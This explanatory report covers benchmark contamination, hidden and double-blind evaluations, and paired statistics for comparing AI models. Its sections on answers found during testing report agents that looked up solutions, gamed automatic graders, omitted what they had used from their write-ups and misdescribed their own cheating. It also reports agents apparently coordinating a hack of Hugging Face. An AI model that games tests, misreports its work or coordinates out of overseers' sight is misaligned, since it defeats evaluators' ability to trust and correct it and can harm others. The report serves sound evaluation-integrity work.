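A newer model can change what a test measures even if the test's files stay the same. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI, which wanted to know whether a model could invent a useful way to train other models. Epoch asked agents to develop a new technique that beat an existing strong method, and compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, which human researchers had recently published, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

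The task works only on a model that has never seen the SDPO paper, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both met this condition. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and no internet access. Sol's best technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after Epoch adjusted for the technique slowing down training. Fable 5's best technique achieved no real improvement.

Before Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had newer training data that probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra achieved the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its own write-up. Owen and Bye believe memorization accounts for most of Astra's score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after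 several experiments went badly.

For the two newer models, the task measured how well they could carry out an idea they already knew, rather than how well they could invent one. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought Astra was a better inventor than Sol. Neither of the newer models matched the original result, so knowing the answer was not enough on this task, though it often would be on a multiple-choice question.

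Epoch could interpret the scores because it knew what the models had to invent and could look for it in their work. Epoch can't make the test valid again for these models or, most likely, for their successors. It plans to repeat the method, and each new round will need a discovery that the latest models have not trained on.

### Answers found during the test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Claude Opus 4.6, describes how online leaks affected a score on BrowseComp. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its program for detecting cheating on the benchmark and rechecked its earlier results. In a run where several agents worked together, the program flagged 11 questions on which they had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

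If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Both treatments are defensible, though marking the answers wrong penalises a model for looking up things it could have worked out, and a rerun gives it a second attempt at questions on which it took a shortcut. Anthropic used the stricter treatment on a single-agent run, marking three more answers wrong, which lowered the score by the same 0.24 points.

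Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged questions. After Anthropic removed the leaks, it got 5 of them right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The formula implies that a weaker model should depend more on leaks, but with only 11 questions per model, the difference between 8 and 5 correct answers could easily be chance.

These corrections are tiny, but leaks can be much more damaging on other benchmarks, as Scale AI found when it blocked access to GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro.

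Government evaluators have searched their own logs for cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that agents had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. Averages like these can hide differences between models. All four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 (three) and o3 (one), two of the more capable models, while nine other models had none.

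CAISI's highest figure, 4.8% of runs on a test of software vulnerabilities, came from a different kind of cheating, in which models satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task. This also inflates scores, but it isn't contamination because the models hadn't learned an answer. Unsuccessful attempts at both kinds of cheating appeared to be much more common than successful ones.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI counted both successful and failed attempts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with the same number of runs for each model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because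 the model it uses to review the logs misses some cases. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

The British rates are far higher than most of the American ones, but this doesn't show that models have become less honest, because AISI tested newer models on different tasks and counts any action that breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, including attacks on the wrong computer. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results. A model can therefore attempt to cheat in 14% of runs without raising its score. Agents can also do harm outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unsanctioned message board where, in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack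 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Evaluators have to read the log of the model's actions.

Evaluators can also leave the answers in the test environment by mistake. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one Cybench task contained the solution, and that agents had found it. Before each run, the pharmacy team could use the assistant's own search tool to look for a few item identifiers and phrases from the marking rules. If the identifier PH-0466 turns up, someone has put the evaluation files where the assistant can read them. The team could also block websites known to discuss its questions, as Anthropic does for some benchmarks, and read the log of every page the assistant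 opened. The log matters more, because a blocklist works only on leaks the team already knows about.

### Detecting exposure in training

No single method finds every leak, partly because outsiders can't search most models' training data.

| Method | Who can use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The developer | Rewordings, unusual formatting, short excerpts |
| Canary strings | The developer, if evaluators have added them | Copies without the string |
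| Memorization probe | Anyone with access to the model | Exposure that helps the model but that it can't recite |
| Date comparison | Anyone who knows the cutoff | Old answers behind new items; training data with no stated date |
| Freshly written equivalent test | Anyone who can write matching items | Small effects, and effects hidden by a change in difficulty |

Anthropic described its text-overlap filters in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. To catch multiple-choice questions, it removed any training document that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark it reports. For longer items, it split documents and test items into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of these runs with an evaluation. A forum post that quotes a single multiple-choice question would pass the first filter, and a thoroughly reworded test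 item would pass both.

Reworded test questions did get into training data. Anthropic noticed this with AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. One question asks for the probability that a random set of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, and then for the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which it had already excluded, and arrived at 27,903/32,768. That fraction would give 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer.

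The correct answer is 237, the sum of the numerator and denominator when 27,904/32,768 is simplified to 109/128. The model apparently gave this answer from memory, since its own working led to a different one. Anthropic searched the training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models that its filters had missed. A grader that checked only the final number would have marked the model's answer correct.

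A canary string is a distinctive, arbitrary sequence of characters that evaluators put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. The pharmacy team could add one to its question files, answer key and saved logs in a few minutes. The method works only if developers choose to filter for the string, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string, for example into a blog post. Anthropic recommends putting canaries in models' saved answers as well as in the tests, because those answers had also entered its training data. OpenAI advises evaluators who publish a dataset to protect it with a password, which keeps web crawlers out.

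Probes like OpenAI's need no access to training data, but they need a target that the model could have learned only from the test. If the rented model can give the dose in PH-0466 without its search tool, it may have learned the dose from the leaflet. The team could instead write a decoy question about a drug that doesn't exist, put an arbitrary dose in the key and exclude the question from the score. A model that gives that dose without access to the files has almost certainly trained on the set or a copy of it. The decoy would show only that a leak had happened, and a model that fails to give the dose might still have trained on the other questions.

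Dates can rule out some leaks. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the training cutoff of Claude Mythos Preview, so the model could not have learned the solutions in training. It also had no tools to look them up, and it scored 97.6%. However, a contest of six problems can't replace a large benchmark, and a stated cutoff may cover only part of the training data. Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2025 for the public web text used to train Claude Opus 4.6, but no separate date for the private sources, which include contractors' work and some users' conversations.

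Giving models a new, equivalent test comes closest to measuring how much exposure to a test's answers inflates scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems that matched the popular public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference.

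In 2026, Anthropic tested whether exposure to the answers had inflated scores on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in its training data. Its researchers rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer but keep the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two rivals' models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so heavy exposure had produced little visible inflation. But the higher scores suggest that the rewritten items were slightly easier, which could hide a small effect, and 100 items can't rule out inflation of a few points.

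The pharmacy team would face the same limit. Suppose the assistant scores about 90% on the 300 old questions and the team writes 100 new ones from the same leaflets. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√( 0.09/300 + 0.09/100 ) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points, so a drop of less than about seven points could be chance. With 300 new questions, the limit would be about five points. Grouping by leaflet would raise both figures.

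This check isn't possible for some benchmarks. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test that includes university exam material, in its training data. Few of the questions could be rewritten at the same difficulty, so it left the benchmark out of its results.

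## Running a final test that developers cannot see

Once a test has leaked, measuring the damage is hard and sometimes impossible, so evaluators try to keep the final test away from developers. For the pharmacy team, a named person outside the development group keeps the 300 final questions. That person can still spoil the test by doing things in the wrong order, such as choosing the pass mark after seeing the score.

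### The steps of a final run

1. Write down the hypothesis, the metric, the pass mark and the exclusions.
2. Freeze the assistant and the protocol.
3. Publish a hash of the sealed items.
4. Check the equipment on development items.
5. Run the test.
6. Save the full logs.
7. Report every final run, including the failed ones.
8. Decide whether anyone may use the test again.

Suppose the hospital will use the assistant only if it answers more than 85% of new questions correctly. That is the hypothesis, and the metric is the share of the 300 answers that the grader accepts. A score of 86% isn't enough, because an assistant with a true rate of 84% could easily reach it by luck. The team can set the pass mark so that an assistant whose true rate is exactly 85% would pass only about 5% of the time:

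pass mark = 0.85 + 1.645 × standard error.

The simple standard error at 85% is 2.1 points. If ρ, the correlation between answers from the same leaflet, is 0.3, grouping raises the standard error to 2.8 points. The pass mark is then about 89.7%, so the assistant needs 270 correct answers.

Some good assistants would also fail with a pass mark this strict. One with a true rate of 90% would pass only about half the time, and one with 92% about five times in six. The team should calculate these odds before it seals the test, while it can still write more questions.

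The exclusions cover cases such as a manufacturer withdrawing a leaflet shortly before the run. If the team chooses the exclusions after the run, it will be tempted to drop questions that the assistant missed.

The team should compute the published hash from a single file that holds the questions, the answer key, the rules (including the pass mark) and a long random string. If it published a separate hash of each answer, a developer could hash every plausible dose, such as "250 mg once a day" or "500 mg once a day", and see which one matched.

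The keeper then runs about twenty tuning questions through the same setup that the final test will use, including the logging and the grader. This exposes a broken connection or a full disk without using any of the final questions.

Running the test can leak it. The assistant's developers probably have a screen that shows recent questions, and the keeper has to disconnect it. It is harder to hide the questions from the supplier, because the assistant sends every question to the supplier's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a company's model this way gives the company the questions in plain text. The company can promise by contract not to log them, but the evaluator has to trust that none will end up in later training. The answer key is also at risk if the grader is a rented model, because each grading request contains a question and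 its correct answer. The keeper can avoid this by using a model with open weights as the grader and running it on the hospital's own computers.

Suppose the first run crashes after 110 questions and the second finishes with 262 correct. The developers then improve the assistant, and it gets 271 correct on the third. A reader who sees only the 271 will think the assistant passed on its first attempt. The report should list all three runs, with the date, the version and the reason for each. Trask and colleagues give the example of a leading AI company that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer.

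The team can reuse the test up to the number of times it set in advance, but reuse also depends on who received the questions during the run. If the supplier's computers processed them in March, the team can still retest the March model within that limit. The supplier may have trained its summer model on the questions, so to test that model the hospital needs new questions or a good reason to trust that the supplier kept to the contract.

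### Who sees the items, the answers and the model

| Arrangement | Who sees the final items | Who sees the answers | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set inside one company | The company's evaluators, and its developers unless something stops them | The same people | The company |
| Public practice set and hidden official set | The organiser; the model's owner may receive them during a run | The organiser | Usually its owner |
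| Neutral host | The host and whoever supplied the data | The same people | The host, during the test |
| Double-blind test | The evaluator | The evaluator | Its owner, with an encrypted copy in a protected computer |
| Continually renewed items | The organiser at first, then often everyone | The same people | Usually its owner |

The pharmacy team uses the first arrangement. It requires few resources, but outsiders have to trust the hospital group's claim that its developers never saw the questions.

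Splitting a benchmark into a public and a hidden part lets developers practise on the kind of item they will meet in the final test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how a model responds to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons runs the official test itself and has released 1,200 of the practice prompts as a demonstration set.

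With two halves of this size, an organiser can spot developers who have fitted their models to the practice prompts. If a model gave acceptable replies to 90% of each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points. If the two halves are equally difficult, a practice score one point above the official score would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. The pharmacy team's 300 final questions are too few to detect such a small gap.

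Continually renewing the test questions solves the problem of old leaks, because a model can't have trained on questions that hadn't been written yet. The pharmacy team could write 40 questions a month from newly published leaflets. But each month's questions might be harder or easier than the previous month's, so the team would have to rerun an older model on them, as it does after any major change to the set. The team would also need pharmacists to write and check questions for as long as the test runs.

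### A neutral host: NIST's programme

When a neutral host runs the final test, no one with a stake in the result controls it. NIST launched a program of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task, and receive measurements of how leading models perform. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment, which keeps the data away from anyone who might train on it. NIST promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

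The programme began with three tests, in which a model receives images and text and must answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events. The launch list included only one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1". NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August. It plans to publish a leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score, and summary reports at least once a year.

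The hospital group could offer its dosing questions as a dataset, but NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase, though it hopes to have hundreds eventually. In the early phases, it will choose tests partly by how easy they are to add. For now, NIST warns against expecting a model's results on these tasks to resemble its results on new ones. A company must hand its model to the government to take part, and because participation is voluntary, a company that expects a poor score can decline.

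### A double-blind test

Companies keep their models' parameters secret because training is expensive and a rival with a copy could use the model freely. Evaluators keep their questions secret for the reasons in the previous section. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to protect both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluator can't see the model's parameters and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

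The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute that used OpenMined's software but only public material.

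The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in working memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. This signed fingerprint is called an attestation. Anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and that the fingerprint matches software they have agreed to. Trask and colleagues set out the steps:

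1. The two sides agree to the test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions of the model or the test to work with.
4. The owner uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
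5. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain blacked-out parts, but these may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed on.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, and its own staff judged them. Google therefore did not learn the prompts or the outputs.

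The participants still needed a good deal of trust, because an enclave keeps out the company that owns the computers only if that company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together to break in. In the pilot, Google owned both the computers and the model, so AVERI relied on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips to keep Google out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues report three further gaps. The most serious is that AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini, and the uninspected code handled AVERI's prompts. This left step 5 incomplete. Rewriting the code with only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted the gap. Second, outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they get an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. The source code is open, however, and outside parties have validated the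 build process. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Small design mistakes can defeat an enclave. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed a different system and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have added code that the fingerprint did not cover.

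AVERI also can't see the parameters, so it can't use them to check whether the model in the enclave is the one Google sells. It could send some harmless questions to both and compare the replies, which would catch a crude substitution but perhaps not a subtle one.

These are reasons to improve the arrangement, but it already protects the prompts better than an ordinary test over the internet in which the developer promises not to log them. It adds less than 5% to the computing, and most of the effort in the pilot went into legal agreements and code review. However, the pilot used a single processor, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot demonstrates a method but gives no evidence of how safe Gemini is.

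### FrontierMath and undisclosed access

A test can also be secret from the public but open to a company whose models it measures. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. The contributing mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or write them in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of its paper, having not mentioned that support in public before.

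In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor on the project complained that most contributors had believed the problems would stay entirely private, and that some of the paper's named authors had probably not known about the funding.

Epoch AI then published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions apart from a holdout of 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch acknowledged that it had not done so consistently.

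Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the post on Epoch's behalf. He apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician also thought the score was genuine, but added that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

These statements may all be true, but outsiders could not check them. A company that has the problems and answers can also keep a promise not to train on them and still score each experimental model on them, keeping the changes that help. This makes the benchmark a development set. Other companies had no such access, so comparisons between their models and OpenAI's were not on equal terms.

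The holdout was supposed to settle the matter. Besiroglu described it as a set that OpenAI had not seen, while the lead mathematician said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch later clarified that it was finalising the 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. This arrangement is weaker than complete secrecy, since a company could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. But it isn't much weaker than an ordinary test, because any company that runs its own model for an outside evaluator also receives the problem statements.

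A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. At a score of 25%, the standard error is about 6 points, so a fall of less than about 13 points from the score on the other problems could be chance. Epoch would have noticed if o3 had simply memorised solutions and dropped to 2% on the holdout, but it probably would not have noticed if leaks or tuning had added five points.

The pharmacy team would face the same doubts if the model's supplier paid for the 300 questions. The team can reduce these doubts by publishing, with the score, who paid for the test, who owns it, who has read the questions and answers, and whose permission the team needs to publish. It should also give this information to the pharmacists who write the questions before they agree to help.

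### What secrecy costs

People outside a project can't find mistakes in questions they can't read. OpenAI, Aggarwal and Hu, and Datacurve were all able to find faults in SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. Nobody outside Scale AI could have checked the 858 tasks the company holds back, though the same methods may well have produced the same faults in them. A hidden test with a bad answer key also harms developers, who receive a low score and can't see why.

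An evaluator can recover some of this scrutiny without publishing the test. Before sealing the final set, the pharmacy team could give a random 60 of the 300 questions to a pharmacist from another hospital, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and check each answer against the leaflet. If the pharmacist found no faults, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the questions were faulty. The team can also publish the questions when it retires them. By then it is too late to correct decisions based on the score, but readers can judge how carefully the team writes its tests.

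*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding test data had no protective effect against saturation. Secrecy is harder to justify if it also fails to keep a benchmark useful. The researchers began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major developers between 2022 and 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear procedures and good public score tables, mostly those in at least five reports, and added others to fill gaps, for a final set of 60. For each benchmark, they recorded its age, size, format and availability, and the scores of its five best models.

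For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues calculated

saturation index = exp( −R² ), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly level, and they treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share rose from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, a trend that could be chance. Public and private benchmarks showed no meaningful difference, and a statistical model that considered all the properties together found no reliable effect of privacy either.

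The comparison is too small to support firm conclusions, and it could miss a large effect of privacy. Only a few of the 60 benchmarks were private (the paper has given the number as both eight and four). If half of the private benchmarks and half of the others were saturated, the 95% interval for the difference in saturation rates would extend about 37 percentage points either side of zero with eight private benchmarks, and about 50 with four.

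The index also depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items, n, with its square root. MATH-500 has 500 problems, and its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Using the square root counts the test as about 22 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. The ordinary formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues would class that index as low, although a gap of one point would still be within the range of chance.

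The study recorded how close the top scores were at one moment, so it can't show whether private benchmarks took longer to saturate. That would require knowing when each benchmark became saturated.

### Saturation and contamination are different problems

Evaluators could measure saturation perfectly and still learn little from it about contamination. Suppose the pharmacy team had two equally hard sets of questions, one sealed and one that had leaked. If models improved until they could answer 99% of all dosing questions, both sets would become saturated at about the same time. A weaker model that had memorised the leaked answers might score 99% on the leaked set and 80% on the sealed set, which would have measured ability accurately in both cases.

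Leaks can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If five models would all score about 80% but one has trained on the answers, that model moves ahead and the saturation index falls. Conversely, LiveBench's makers regularly renew its questions to limit contamination, yet Akhtar and colleagues give it an index of 0.99 because the five best models all scored around 79%. They call this stagnation, since the models were level with one another but well short of full marks.

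Akhtar and colleagues' result suggests that a hidden test may not go on separating the best models for years, but they note that saturation may reflect real mastery. If three suppliers' models each answered 298 of the hospital's 300 sealed questions correctly, the hospital could no longer use the test to rank them, but it would have good evidence that all three could handle questions of that kind. To learn whether keeping questions secret prevents inflated scores, evaluators have to compare the same models on sealed and exposed questions of equal difficulty, as Scale AI did with its new school mathematics problems.

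## Comparing models on a shared benchmark

The contract for the pharmacy assistant's model is coming up for renewal, and a rival supplier has offered a cheaper one. On a public benchmark of 500 questions about medicines, the suppliers report scores of 80% for the current model, A, and 77% for the rival's model, B. The three-point gap could reflect a real difference between the models, a difference in how the suppliers ran the test, or chance.

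### What must be the same

The hospital should first check that both suppliers used the same questions in the same version. If A's supplier dropped twenty disputed questions and B's supplier kept them, the hospital can compare the models only on the 480 that both answered.

The graders and the number of attempts must also match. Even a rule about whether cheating counts as failure can change a result greatly. Some groups allow several attempts and count an item as correct if any of them succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 60% with one attempt and 99% with five. A pharmacist looking up a dose can't tell which of five answers is right, so the hospital needs the one-attempt figure.

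The models must also have the same tools, because a model with web access may find answers that another has to work out. Their budgets must match too, meaning the amount of text, time or money a model may spend on an item. Arena, the public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, treats the same model with different budgets as different entrants. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* has separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at its "High" and "Max" reasoning settings, and for GPT-5.6 Sol alone and inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software. If B matches A only by writing ten times as much before it answers, the hospital would pay for the extra text and its pharmacists would wait longer.

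Finally, the suppliers must average in the same way. Suppose 400 of the benchmark's questions concern adults and 100 concern children:

| | Adults (400 questions) | Children (100 questions) | Average over all questions | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 (85%) | 60 (60%) | 80% | 72.5% |
| B | 312 (78%) | 73 (73%) | 77% | 75.5% |

Model A leads if every question counts equally, and model B leads if the two groups count equally. The pharmacy assistant answers questions about adults only, so the most relevant comparison is between the scores on those questions, 85% and 78%.

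In October 2026, Arena changed an average of this kind, one of its scores for agents. The old score measured how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command. Sessions with no failures didn't count, so a model that never failed got no credit. The new score counts failures per command, and a language model now judges what counts as a failure. Arena reports that many models' scores shifted as a result.

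US government guidance on these choices still seems to exist only as a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote it, groups its voluntary practices into three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, asks NIST to treat reliability as an objective too, because accuracy alone isn't enough. International guidance from NAAIMES refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 for the extra difficulties of testing agents.

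### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

The hardest choice in a protocol is whether to give every model the same prompt, and defining the objective first helps with it. When Biderman and colleagues ran ARC Challenge, Mistral-7B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 12 points with one style of prompt and by 45 with the other, and each gap is correct for the prompt style used.

Giving every model the same prompt suits a public benchmark, where nobody can tune a prompt for hundreds of models, and a buyer who will use a model without customising it. But the prompt may favour one model by accident. The hospital's developers revised their instructions fifty times, each time after reading A's mistakes. If the hospital runs B with those instructions, it learns how B would perform if it replaced A without any further changes to the prompt.

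Tuning a prompt for each model shows how well it could perform for the hospital after a few weeks of work, which matters more for a three-year contract. To keep the comparison fair, the developers should then put the same effort into both models, such as trying twenty prompts on each. They should pick each model's best prompt on the tuning set, then compare the models with those prompts on other questions.

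The same choice arises in public rankings. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A later version of the rules omits that permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

### Comparing answers item by item

Suppose the hospital runs both models itself under one protocol and gets the same totals as the suppliers, 400 correct for A and 385 for B. It can now match up the answers:

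| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

With only the two percentages, the hospital would have to treat the runs as separate samples. The standard error of the difference would be

√( 0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500 ) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. The 95% interval would run from B leading by 2 points to A leading by 8, so the lead could easily be chance.

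This calculation allows for the possibility that A got easier questions than B. That can't have happened here, because both models answered the same 500. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each item. An item counts as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average is still 0.03, but its standard error is

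√( ( (30 + 15) / 500 − 0.03² ) / 500 ) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. The interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points in A's favour. A is probably the better model on questions of this kind, though perhaps only slightly.

The 455 items on which the models did equally well can't show which is better. On the other 45, A won 30 and B won 15. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

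Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the relation

paired SE² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B),

where SE is the standard error and r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. Here r is about 0.74. If A alone had been right on 80 items and B alone on 65, the totals would still be 400 and 385, but r would be about 0.14 and the paired standard error 2.4 points. Readers can't work out the paired figure from two published percentages, so Miller asks for reports to include the correlation and the paired standard error.

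The correction for grouping also applies here when questions are related. Suppose the 500 questions came in sets of four from 125 leaflets, and the differences within a leaflet had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error would rise to about 1.8 points, and the interval would include zero again.

### Randomness in the answers

Some of the remaining error comes from the models' own randomness, since A might answer the same question differently if asked again. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but this doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model always misses to questions it always gets right. Averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging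 four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against turning off the randomness to save compute. On a true-or-false question, the model would then always give its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of being right would become 100%, and a 40% chance would become 0%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance from the choice of questions. The total variance is then the same as with one random answer per question, and averaging more answers no longer reduces it.

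*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured these sources of error across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing alone gives a standard error of about 4 points, and also averaging answers reduces it to 1 to 2 points. The paper also explains that a ranking generally can't give each model one error bar that works for every comparison, because the error depends on which two models are compared. Model A may make nearly the same mistakes as model B but quite different ones from model C.

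The usual standard errors may still be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing from the same year that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%. If the hospital's standard error of 1.3 points were understated by that much, the true figure would be between about 2.2 and 3.3 points, and A's lead would no longer be clear. To test its method, the hospital could copy one of the paper's own checks and compare two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a method that often produces a clear winner is faulty.

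*evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for comparing models. It notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The library takes a table of results for each item instead of a pair of averages. None of its methods is new, and most are decades old, so evaluators have little excuse for not using them.

Counting wins across several benchmarks is no substitute for this analysis. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares them on three real benchmarks:

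| Benchmark | Leader | Lead | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | Galleon | 2.5 points | 0.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Dreadnought | 3.1 points | 2.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | Dreadnought | 2.7 points | 1.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three, and by wider margins, but only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would easily produce.

### Why a ranking may carry over when a score does not

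Even if model A really is better on the benchmark, its 80% score there is a poor predictor of its score on the hospital's own questions. Rankings carry over to new data better than accuracy figures do, so Moritz Hardt concludes in the book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, matching ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The order also stayed almost the same on the rebuilt image tests of 2019.

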